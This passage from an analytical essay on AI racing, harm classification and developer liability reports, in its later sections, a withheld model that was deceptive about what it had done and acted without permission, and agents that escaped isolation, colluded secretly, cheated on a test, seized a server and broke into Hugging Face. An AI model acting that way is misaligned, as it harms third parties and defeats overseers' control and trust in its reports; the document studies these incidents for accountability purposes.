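Managers who say they had no choice usually assume that racing was at least good for their company. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute a similar assumption about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. They focus on powerful states but also have other major AI developers in mind. They argue that racing substantially raises the risk of catastrophe, partly by destabilizing relations between nuclear rivals and partly by leaving safety researchers too little time to be effective. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, so winning may bring less than racers expect. They think cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk.

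Gan's model partly supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for cooperation. By its payoff formula, each developer would be worth more than three times as much under a common rule as in the race, because its business would be much more likely to survive. But a developer can choose only its own speed, not a common rule, and slowing down while its rivals race leaves it worse off. The case for cooperation is therefore more useful to a government that can negotiate a treaty than to a manager choosing a launch date.

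Their doubts about the prize apply more directly to companies. In Gan's scenario, if a head start mattered half as much as in the baseline, developers would use 8% of their computing power for research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49% instead of 75%. If a head start is really worth only half as much as managers believe, about 26 percentage points of the danger would come from their mistake, and they could remove it by thinking harder about their market, without a treaty or regulation.

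An investigator should therefore ask the managers in the test case why they thought a three-month lag would matter so much. They may have had good evidence, such as a large customer about to sign a long contract with whichever company released first. If they only assumed that being second would be a disaster, calling the cause structural blames competition for a judgement the managers made themselves.

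### OpenAI's halted release

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. Zeff (2026) first reported the decision in the Wall Street Journal on September 28, in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help.

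Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, and was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Jain said the version "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

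OpenAI's managers therefore had a specific warning from their own researchers, a launch date and several strong competitors, and they did not launch. This is close to the test case, except that the developer in the test case released its system. It disproves the claim that competition always forces leading developers to launch. How much more it proves depends on how much OpenAI lost by waiting, and there are reasons to think it lost fairly little.

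OpenAI already had a very strong product on the market in GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI was also selling GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model from the newer generation, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) used that model's prices for comparison. Customers who wanted OpenAI's best model could keep using one that was less than a month old.

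The gap was also short, at seven weeks from the halt to the next release. OpenAI told the Journal that it would concentrate on making future models safer, and it expected those to be more capable still. It released the next one, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. The delay did not leave OpenAI far behind. According to the company, the new model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at a twentieth of the cost.

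OpenAI's competitors may have been putting less pressure on it than usual. Beaumont described a wider push in the industry to slow down until safety measures could catch up, and Altman had joined other leaders in calling for a slowdown. Political pressure, however, was unusually strong. The announcement came the day before AI executives met President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. Holding back a model that week may have earned OpenAI goodwill that it would not have earned at another time.

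OpenAI also had recent reasons to be careful that weren't specific to this model. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it paused some of its AI training for two weeks, and its largest planned runs of one kind of training were still on hold in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September, it stopped training its most advanced models again after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that this pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) added that the company had tightened its security and barred internet access.

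The pauses in training are in some ways better evidence of choice than the halted release, because they delayed models that did not yet exist and that OpenAI could not replace with a product already on sale. But the pauses were short and followed incidents that had embarrassed the company. They show that a developer can stop after something has gone wrong, whereas the managers in the test case had only an estimate to act on.

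Outside experts welcomed the halt in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such decisions should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process, and called for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found the debate strange, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes failed. Baronchelli also noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to tell how likely the model was to cause harm.

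The comparison with cars is a good reply to the claim that competition excuses a dangerous release, because carmakers compete fiercely too. It also shows why the structural perspective is still useful. A carmaker that spends money on good brakes knows that the law requires its competitors to do the same, but OpenAI had no such assurance when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

The evidence about OpenAI's motives comes almost entirely from OpenAI, and one halted release does not show how often companies give in to the same pressure without announcing it. It would also help to know how GPT-6.2 Astra did on the two evaluations that its withheld predecessor had failed. If it did clearly better, the seven-week delay made the release somewhat safer, but if it did about as badly, OpenAI may have given in to competition after a short delay.

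The managers in the test case could fairly reply that OpenAI's position was much easier than theirs. OpenAI waited seven weeks with a recent model on sale, while they would have had to wait six months, with a rival launching halfway through. That might justify a more lenient view of them. But they would then be conceding that waiting was possible and arguing only that it would have hurt their business too much.

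## What to do when no category fits or several do

The three tests give mixed results for the test case. Any failure would be an accident, the release was reckless unless the race justified it, and competition pressured the managers to release but did not force them to. An official whose form lists the three categories may not know which one to tick, or whether to tick more than one.

### Whether the categories cover every case

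People who design classifications usually want the categories to be exhaustive, so that every case fits somewhere, and exclusive, so that no case fits in two places. Whether accident and misuse meet these standards depends on their definitions. Each word has a broad and a narrow meaning, and the test case lands in a different place under each of the four combinations:

| | Misuse is malicious use only | Misuse is any unethical use |
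|---|---|---|
| Accident is any unsought harm | Accident | Both |
| Accident is blameless harm only | Neither | Misuse |

The table assumes that the race did not justify the release, and that releasing a system counts as using it.

Two of the combinations put every harm in exactly one category. The first defines an accident as any unsought harm and misuse as malicious use, so the official sorts harms by whether anybody wanted them. The accident category then includes both the knowing release of unsafe AI and failures that no amount of testing would have caught, though only the knowing release calls for an inquiry into the managers. The second defines an accident as blameless and misuse as any unethical use, so the official sorts harms by whether anybody was at fault, which puts the managers in the same category as terrorists.

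The other two combinations mix the two criteria, so reckless and negligent cases fit either no category or more than one. Two people can agree on every fact about a release and still disagree about whether it fits the categories, because one of them defines "accident" more narrowly.

### Intent and intervention

The table omits structural risk because that category sorts harms by what would have to change to prevent them, while accident and misuse sort them by what somebody intended.

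These questions can have any combination of answers. A fraudster who clones voices with AI intends harm, but if the police arrest one fraudster and others take over the business within a week, the problem is also structural. A programming error that one company made and could have fixed is neither malicious nor structural. The computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell give an example in *TASRA* (2023) that is structural but not malicious. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes, and nobody in particular was primarily responsible.

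In the test case, an official can find both that nobody sought the harm and that competition contributed to it. The label "accident" addresses whether anyone intended the harm and "structural" addresses whether outside pressures contributed, so choosing only one leaves the other question unanswered.

### A decision tree with no gaps

Critch and Russell set out to build an exhaustive classification, using a method borrowed from fault trees, which safety engineers use to check that they have considered every way a system can fail. Each question in their tree divides the remaining cases in two, so every case has a place. The tree covers harm on the scale of a whole society and sorts it by accountability: whose actions led to the risk, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately.

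If the failure in the test case were that large, an investigator would go through the tree like this:

1. Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? Yes, the developer is. (If not, the harm comes under "diffusion of responsibility".)
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? Yes, assuming they expected a powerful system to find many users. (If not, the impact was "bigger than expected".)
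3. Did they expect the technology to pose a substantial risk to society? Yes, if a 5% chance of serious failure is substantial. (If not, the impact was "worse than expected".)
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? No, so the harm comes under "willful indifference".

A last question separates criminals from states, but it applies only to creators who meant to cause harm.

Willful indifference covers creators who allow widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing something else, such as profit or influence. It fits the test case better than "accident" or "misuse" because it distinguishes the managers from people who were unlucky or malicious. The name is slightly unfair to the managers, since they would have waited without a rival. Critch and Russell illustrate the category with an invented company whose automated testing system learns to win users by making them cause problems for one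 another. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing its profitable strategy. An outside audit finds no fault because nobody can interpret the system. The story has no rival, so the category includes greed as well as competitive pressure.

The classification depends heavily on the third question. If managers thought a 5% risk was too small to be "substantial", their release would leave the tree one step earlier and be classed with well-intentioned products that turned out badly. The tree sets no number for "substantial", so a developer that wanted a more favorable label would do best to dispute the size of the risk.

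The result also depends on whether the investigator is classifying one company's system or the industry's. Suppose the rival releases its system too, each company has hurried because of the other, and the two systems together cause the harm. No unified group created both, so the answer to the first question is no, and the harm comes under diffusion of responsibility, which Critch and Russell compare to a tragedy of the commons. The investigator then never asks what the managers expected, even though the managers knew as much as before, so a developer under investigation would prefer the investigator to start with the industry.

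The same choice between categories arises in an earlier tree, from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). *ARCHES* deals with the deployment of misaligned AI too powerful for humanity to stop, whereas *TASRA* deals with many kinds of harm. The first category in the *ARCHES* tree is uncoordinated development. Only cases with a single development team go on to the later categories, which include failing to recognise the danger, losing control of the deployment, and deploying the system voluntarily. A race-driven release could count as uncoordinated development or as voluntary deployment, depending on whether one looks at the race or at the company.

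Critch and Russell point out that a classification can be exhaustive but useless, such as one that sorts harms by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month. They think a classification is useful only if it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. In the test case, the tree is good for identifying who is accountable but less helpful for deciding where to intervene. Critch and Russell recommend industry-wide standards that companies cannot ignore, backed by regulators and laws, for willful indifference, and new norms and regulation where responsibility is diffuse. Choosing between these two categories matters much more for the managers' reputations than for the choice of remedy.

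### Four areas chosen by remedy

Google DeepMind's classification starts from the remedies. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, group risks that call for similar precautions. Dafoe, who helped to introduce the structural perspective in 2019, is one of the authors. They describe four areas:

| Area | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent |
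| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will |
| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact, and changing one of them would not have prevented the harm |

The failure in the test case would be misalignment or a mistake, depending on what the system "knew", a word Shah and colleagues use very broadly. A chatbot that has learned to agree with its users counts as knowing, because the cause of its behaviour lies in the system or its training. But if a chatbot jokes about death to somebody at a funeral and nobody told it where the user was, it has made a mistake.

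The decision to release the system is harder to classify. Misuse means that a user acts against the developer's intentions, and misalignment means that the system does. A developer that knowingly releases a dangerous system is not acting against its own intentions, so neither definition covers it. The structural definition is close to the single-actor test, which the test case does not clearly pass. A reckless release by a developer with no rivals would not fit any of the categories.

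Shah and colleagues discuss competitive pressure when they consider mistakes. They think a mistake alone is unlikely to cause severe harm, because ordinary safety engineering prevents most such disasters, but they describe two exceptions. An AI system doing research might invent something destructive without realising it. And in military settings, where the stakes are extreme, competition could lead people to deploy AI despite the risks. The second exception is a race-driven release, but the paper treats the race as a reason a mistake might be severe, not as a separate kind of risk.

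Shah and colleagues say their risk areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They also leave structural risks out of the rest of the paper, partly because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions that one developer cannot create. That is reasonable in a plan for a developer's own engineers, but a regulator judging a developer needs a classification in which the developer can be at fault.

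### Coding the causes separately

Another approach is to record several facts about each risk instead of choosing one category. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing classifications and codes their causes by entity (whether a human or an AI system caused the risk), intent (whether the outcome was intentional) and timing (whether the risk arises before or after deployment). Each of the three has an "other" code for unclear or mixed cases.

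The failure in the test case is easy to code as AI, unintentional and after deployment. About 14% of the risks in the repository have this combination, which makes it the second most common. The release was a human decision made before anyone used the system, but its intent is difficult to code. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected. If the safety team had put the chance of failure at 99%, the failure would have been an expected outcome of trying to win customers, and therefore intentional, even though nobody wanted it. At 5%, the managers expected the release to go well, so the code is presumably "unintentional", the same as for managers who had never tested the system.

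The repository therefore usefully separates the failure from the release, but it does not separate recklessness from negligence or bad luck. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that attributing a risk to either a human or an AI system simplifies cases in which both contributed. They also acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users can code new risks reliably, so two officials might code the same release differently.

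### Racing as a cause or a category

Researchers also disagree about whether racing is a kind of risk or a cause of other kinds. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues treated it as one of four categories of catastrophic risk, alongside malicious use, organisational risks and rogue AIs, according to Chin (2025) in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly list competitive deployment separately from misaligned AI, harmful human use and organisational failure. They argue that these pathways may have different causes and require different safeguards, and that their interactions are no reason to merge them.

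The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats racing as a cause and discusses it under market failures, where a company's incentives differ from what would be best for society. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, while many of the harms from an unsafe system fall on other people. Bengio and colleagues apply similar reasoning to governments, which may accept weaker safety measures if they think other countries are doing so.

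Slattery and colleagues define "competitive dynamics" as competition that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. It is one of the 24 subdomains in their second classification, which sorts risks by the type of hazard or harm, and they place it under socioeconomic and environmental harm, separate from failures of AI systems. That placement seems to agree with Hendrycks, but their definition describes a cause of unsafe releases, and the harm still has to come from something else. A race injures nobody until, for example, a rushed system fails or a criminal steals one from a company that has economised on security. If an official counts an injury from a failed system under both "race" and "malfunction", the statistics include it twice.

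It is therefore more accurate to treat racing as a cause, though it can still deserve its own heading. Drink-driving is a cause of road collisions, not a type of collision like a head-on crash, but officials count it separately because it needs its own remedies. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing races would want a similar count.

### How experts rated competitive dynamics

The Delphi study of 272 experts shows both the use and the drawbacks of a separate heading. Saeri and colleagues asked the panel to rate competitive dynamics alongside several risks that a race might cause. It scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list of 24. The experts also estimated the chance of catastrophic harm within five years in two scenarios:

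| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

In the second scenario, organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept this description short, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

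The panel expected these efforts to cut the danger from competitive dynamics by more than half, a larger proportional fall than for the other three. This suggests that the experts thought racing was relatively treatable. Saeri and colleagues caution that the largest falls might also reflect measures already under way, or higher estimates having further to fall. The second explanation doesn't fit well here, because competitive dynamics had the lowest starting estimate of the four.

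The estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for competitive dynamics under business as usual runs from 12.0% to 21.6% and overlaps the intervals for the other three risks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

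Adding the percentages together would be a mistake. If a developer in a race released a system that helped someone build a biological weapon, an expert could reasonably count the same deaths under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their risks overlap and that their classification required distinct labels. Every expert chose the three risks that concerned them most, and competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often. Perhaps some saw racing as a route to harms they had already chosen, but the study cannot show this.

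The panel held developers responsible despite competition, giving developers of general-purpose AI a median responsibility score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all of the 24 risks. It usually scored governments, regulators and standards bodies just as highly. Saeri and colleagues warn that sharing responsibility among many parties can create an "accountability sink", in which nobody is responsible. Competition makes this more likely because it puts careful developers at a disadvantage and gives them a reason to lobby for weaker rules.

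### A fourth category, several labels or none

If the three standard categories do not work, an official could add a fourth for recklessness. This would fill the gap between blameless accidents and malicious misuse, and most people would understand it. It would also let a regulator count reckless releases and see whether they were becoming more common. Critch and Russell's tree already has a similar category, willful indifference.

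An official cannot classify a release as reckless without first deciding that the risk was substantial and unjustified, which may take a long investigation. Negligence would then need a fifth category, or releases by developers that avoided testing would be classified as accidents again. A recklessness category also doesn't account for competition. It would group managers who released at 5% out of impatience with managers who had a rival three months away, although a common rule might have stopped only the second group.

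The official could instead keep the three categories and apply every label that fits. Shah and colleagues recommend something similar for mixed cases. In their example, a misaligned AI system recruits a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself, a case that calls for precautions against both misalignment and misuse. Slattery and colleagues also allow a risk to belong to more than one domain. This approach needs no new vocabulary and works with existing databases.

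A bare list of labels is easy to misread. If the official records the test case as "accident, structural", the developer's lawyers can quote "accident" and its lobbyists can quote "structural", and neither label shows that the managers had seen the estimate. "Structural" also does little to distinguish one case from another, because almost every release is made under some commercial pressure. The official can make the list more useful by labelling the failure and the release separately.

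The third option is to drop the labels and describe intent, competence and incentives, the three causes listed in a comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. An official can then record that the managers knew of the danger and that they were under heavy pressure, without implying that one fact cancels the other. Each cause also calls for a different remedy. Better training might help an incompetent team, for example, but it would not have changed what the managers in the test case did.

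Chin sets a precedent by describing AI risks along seven dimensions, most of which have matching remedies. They include whether a risk spreads to people outside the activity and whether it develops through feedback loops, both of which are relevant to a race. Chin compares the approach to psychiatric diagnosis, where specialists use dimensions as well as categories because patients' problems do not fit neatly into categories.

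The old difficulty can return in Chin's scheme too, because its intent dimension has only two values, intentional and unintentional, which Chin links to misuse and accident. The test case would be recorded as "unintentional", with no mention that the managers knew the AI was unsafe. "Competency" would not record this either, because it refers to the AI model and not to the people who built it. A description of intent is therefore useful only if it is about as detailed as the Model Penal Code's scale of mental states.

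Descriptions have practical drawbacks too. They take longer to write, and a regulator cannot easily count or compare them. A timid official could also describe a release at length without stating that anyone had done wrong.

For a single investigation, the description is worth the extra work because the choice of remedy depends on details that the labels leave out. Someone coding thousands of incidents for a database will probably have to use labels. An official can use both by writing the description first and choosing labels based on it, because starting with a label may lead the official to look only for facts that support it.

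### A record for the test case

A completed record for the test case might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intent | The managers did not want a failure. They knew of an estimated 5% chance of one and released the system anyway. |
| Competence | The safety team found the danger, estimated it and told the managers. There is no sign that poor testing or poor communication contributed. |
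| Incentives | A rival was due to release in three months. Without a rival, the developer would have waited. |
| Alternative | Six more months of safety work, which would have cut the estimate to 1% but put the developer three months behind. |
| Effect of waiting | Four percentage points less risk from this developer's system. The effect on the total danger depends on the rival. |
| Justification | None established. The managers would need evidence that releasing first would make the rival's system safer or keep it off the market. |
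| Unknown | How dangerous the rival's system is, and why the managers thought a three-month lag would matter so much. |
| Labels, if required | Release: race-driven, and reckless unless justified. Failure, if one occurs: accident. |

On the day of the release, the official can complete everything except the last label. But Critch and Russell's tree starts from a harm that has already happened, so it is little help with releases that turn out well.

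Most of the entries are facts that the developer could confirm or dispute. The justification and the labels contain the judgements, and a reader can see the basis for them. If it later emerged that the rival had withdrawn its system because of the early release, the official could revise the justification, the labels and the effect of waiting, and leave the other entries unchanged.

In real cases, more of the record would be uncertain. For the launch of GPT-4o, an investigator could record the rushed testing as a fact under "competence", but the race with Google only as an allegation under "incentives". An investigator who had to either tick "structural" or leave it blank would have to treat that allegation as true or false.

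## Choosing remedies aimed at the developer

In the test case, the developer did something wrong unless the race justified the release. The law can already make a wrongdoer compensate its victims, pay more than they lost, or change how it operates. These remedies differ mostly in how much a claimant has to prove about what the managers knew.

### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence suit, the claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and harmed them as a result. The developer can be liable even if its managers didn't notice the danger, as long as a reasonable developer would have. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, law professor Gabriel Weil's summary of his own proposals, lists the need to prove negligence as one of two main shortcomings of current US law on AI harm. The 5% estimate would help a claimant,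 who would also have to show that waiting six months was a reasonable precaution.

One common test of reasonableness is the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, which *Unsettled Law* (2024) recommends for harms from AI. A defendant is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a serious failure in the test case would do $10 billion of harm. Waiting lowers the probability of that failure by four percentage points, which reduces the expected harm by $400 million, so the release was negligent if waiting would have cost less than that.

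The difficulty is deciding whose costs to count. If being first is worth $1 billion to the developer, it can argue that waiting was too expensive. But most of that $1 billion is business that would otherwise have gone to the rival, so society loses little when the developer waits. On this reading, the profit from being first does not count as a cost of taking care, and a larger profit is no defence. Juries rarely make this calculation explicitly, but a developer's lawyers will certainly mention what the delay would have cost.

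The claimant must also prove that the carelessness caused the harm, which is fairly easy here. Civil courts usually require only that this be more likely than not, and if safety work would have prevented four out of five serious failures, there is an 80% chance that it would have prevented this one. If six months of work had cut the risk only from 5% to 3%, the chance would be 40%, and a claimant with no better evidence would lose.

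Strict liability avoids most of these arguments. It makes people pay for injuries caused by certain activities even if they were careful, because those activities are uncommon and remain dangerous however carefully people do them. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite. The safety team's estimate and the rival's launch date would not affect compensation. The claimant would have to show only that the system caused the harm and that releasing it was the kind of activity the rule covers.

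Weil thinks frontier AI development should qualify, but says his proposals are much more controversial than his account of existing law. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites research finding that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else, and notes that strict liability makes the law more predictable. *Acting with AI* (2026) would apply strict liability mainly when an AI system works as a bounded tool and has a defect. It argues that where a person and an AI system have shared control over a long task, courts need to look at how they shared it. In the test case, courts would not need to do this if the system failed by itself, but they would if a customer had ignored warnings and let it run unsupervised.

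Punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish and deter, require the most proof about the managers' state of mind. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety, which is close to recklessness. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have been responsible for the conduct or approved it. A warning that went no higher than a junior engineer would therefore not be enough.

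The best-known precedent is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981). Richard Grimshaw, aged 13, was badly burned when a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the company could have fixed it cheaply. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. An appeals court upheld the smaller award without requiring proof that Ford intended to hurt anyone.

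### Why industry custom is not a full defence

The managers might answer a negligence claim by saying that every developer releases systems with similar risks. American courts have had grounds to reject this defense since *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). In that case, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The trial judge held that the tugs were unseaworthy because they had no radio receivers. With radios, they would have heard the weather warnings in time to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater.

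Few tug companies supplied radios in 1928, so the owner could fairly say that it had done what most of the trade did. Learned Hand, writing for the Second Circuit, accepted that common practice is usually reasonable care. But he added that an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that courts must have the last word. Later judges quote his statement that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

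Custom still counts as evidence. If no developer had ever delayed a finished system for six months, a jury might reasonably doubt that such a delay was practical. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra makes it harder to argue that delay is impractical, at least for delays of a few weeks.

The comparison with radios is weaker in one respect, because a receiver was cheap and a tug that carried one did not lose customers to tugs without one. In the test case, waiting is expensive because the rival will not wait. Whether *The T. J. Hooper* defeats the excuse that everyone was doing it therefore depends on the earlier question of whether lost business counts as a cost of taking care. Competition can make a dangerous custom look reasonable if lost business counts, but otherwise the custom shows only that everyone who followed it was negligent.

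### What damages would change the decision

Suppose the developer expects to earn an extra $300 million by releasing now, but strict liability would make it pay for any serious failure. Releasing now raises the chance of paying by four percentage points. Managers who care only about money will wait if the damages would exceed $7.5 billion, because 4% of that is $300 million.

| Damages if the system fails | What the developer can pay | Extra expected cost of releasing now | Decision |
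|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | All of it | $40 million | Release |
| $7.5 billion | All of it | $300 million | Indifferent |
| $10 billion | All of it | $400 million | Wait |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | $200 million | Release |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $200 million | Release |

Full compensation for $10 billion of harm is therefore enough to deter a developer that can pay it and expects to be caught. If victims would win only half the time, the award would have to reach $15 billion. If being first were worth $1 billion, the award would have to reach $25 billion, two and a half times the harm, even if victims always won. A large prize for being first is therefore a separate reason for punitive damages, since compensation may be too small to outweigh it.

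Negligence could deter slightly better than strict liability in this example. A developer that waited would have taken reasonable care, so it would owe nothing if the remaining 1% risk came true. Waiting would therefore eliminate its 5% chance of paying damages, whereas under strict liability it would only reduce that chance to 1%. The break-even award falls to $6 billion. But this advantage disappears if courts often misjudge what was reasonable.

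The last two rows of the table show why bigger awards eventually stop working. A company with $5 billion cannot lose more than $5 billion, so raising the damages from $10 billion to $100 billion does not change what it stands to lose. Weil makes the same point in Noema with the example of an AI system that kills a million people. US transport regulators have valued a life at roughly $13 million, which would put the harm at about $13 trillion. For a developer worth $500 billion, releasing now would add at most $20 billion to its expected losses but $520 billion to the expected harm, so it would have a financial reason to consider less than 4% of the added harm.

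In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for a disaster before it happens, through punitive damages in smaller cases that are related to the larger danger and where the developer can afford to pay. According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the aim is for developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

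For example, suppose a system has a 5% chance of a failure that costs $100 million, and a 0.1% chance of a related disaster that costs $100 billion and leaves nobody to pay. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million. To make the developer expect to pay that much, a court would need to add $2 billion in punitive damages to the award for each smaller failure. That is 20 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards much above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. Weil's second complaint about current law is that it restricts punitive damages too tightly.

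The proposal also depends on small failures happening first and resembling the disaster. Weil acknowledges on the LawAI blog that some dangers may not produce such failures first. In a comment under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he agrees that companies might learn to prevent the small failures without doing much about the large one. To address this, he proposes making punitive damages highest for the kinds of failure that a developer could best prevent by also reducing the catastrophic risk. Courts do not yet have the technical knowledge this would require.

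Insurance makes developers pay before anything goes wrong. If the developer had to buy $10 billion of cover, an insurer that knew about the estimate would charge about $400 million more for a release now than for one in six months. Even a company with only $5 billion would then face the full extra cost. Weil would require more cover for more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict but limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents, broadly like the rules for nuclear power. A limit makes the risk insurable but also caps the deterrent, so a regulator that sets it too low would recreate the problem in the last row of the table.

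None of these sums includes a charge for making the developer's rivals hurry. Weil thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold a leading developer liable for harm that its competitors later cause by racing to catch up.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. The case is a useful test of these remedies because there is unusually good evidence about what happened, including some about what OpenAI's staff knew.

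Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which requires them to exploit a software flaw. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and the agents worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

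The investigators had access to more than a thousand transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI could redact confidential information. But they studied the agents rather than the company. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary that they did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and that nearly all their data came from one week in July. OpenAI's own account is the best public evidence of what its staff knew.

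| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server that supplied software |
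| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed after two days of fixes |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI adds that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Its on-call staff had found the board a week earlier, so the company seems to have had the information but not passed it to the people who needed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The accompanying technical report has nearly the same sentence with "could" in place of "should", a difference a lawyer would notice because "should" comes close to admitting negligence.

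The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI was experimenting on models that it "knew to be dangerous", with too little supervision and in a test environment that agents could break out of. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards for its experiments, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions and obstructing the state's investigation. OpenAI has not yet had to answer these allegations in court.

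*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a press statement in which OpenAI said the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The complaint about being singled out is a version of the tug owner's argument. It might persuade the state to regulate other developers too, but if OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, other labs having the same problem would not make them adequate.

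OpenAI has a better argument about the missing safeguards. It runs these tests to find out what a model can do at its most dangerous, and the usual restrictions would hide that. This explains why it removed the restrictions, but not why nobody was watching closely. Monitoring would not have spoiled the test, and OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in many other settings. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Under the Hand formula, monitoring looks like a low-burden precaution against a serious harm.

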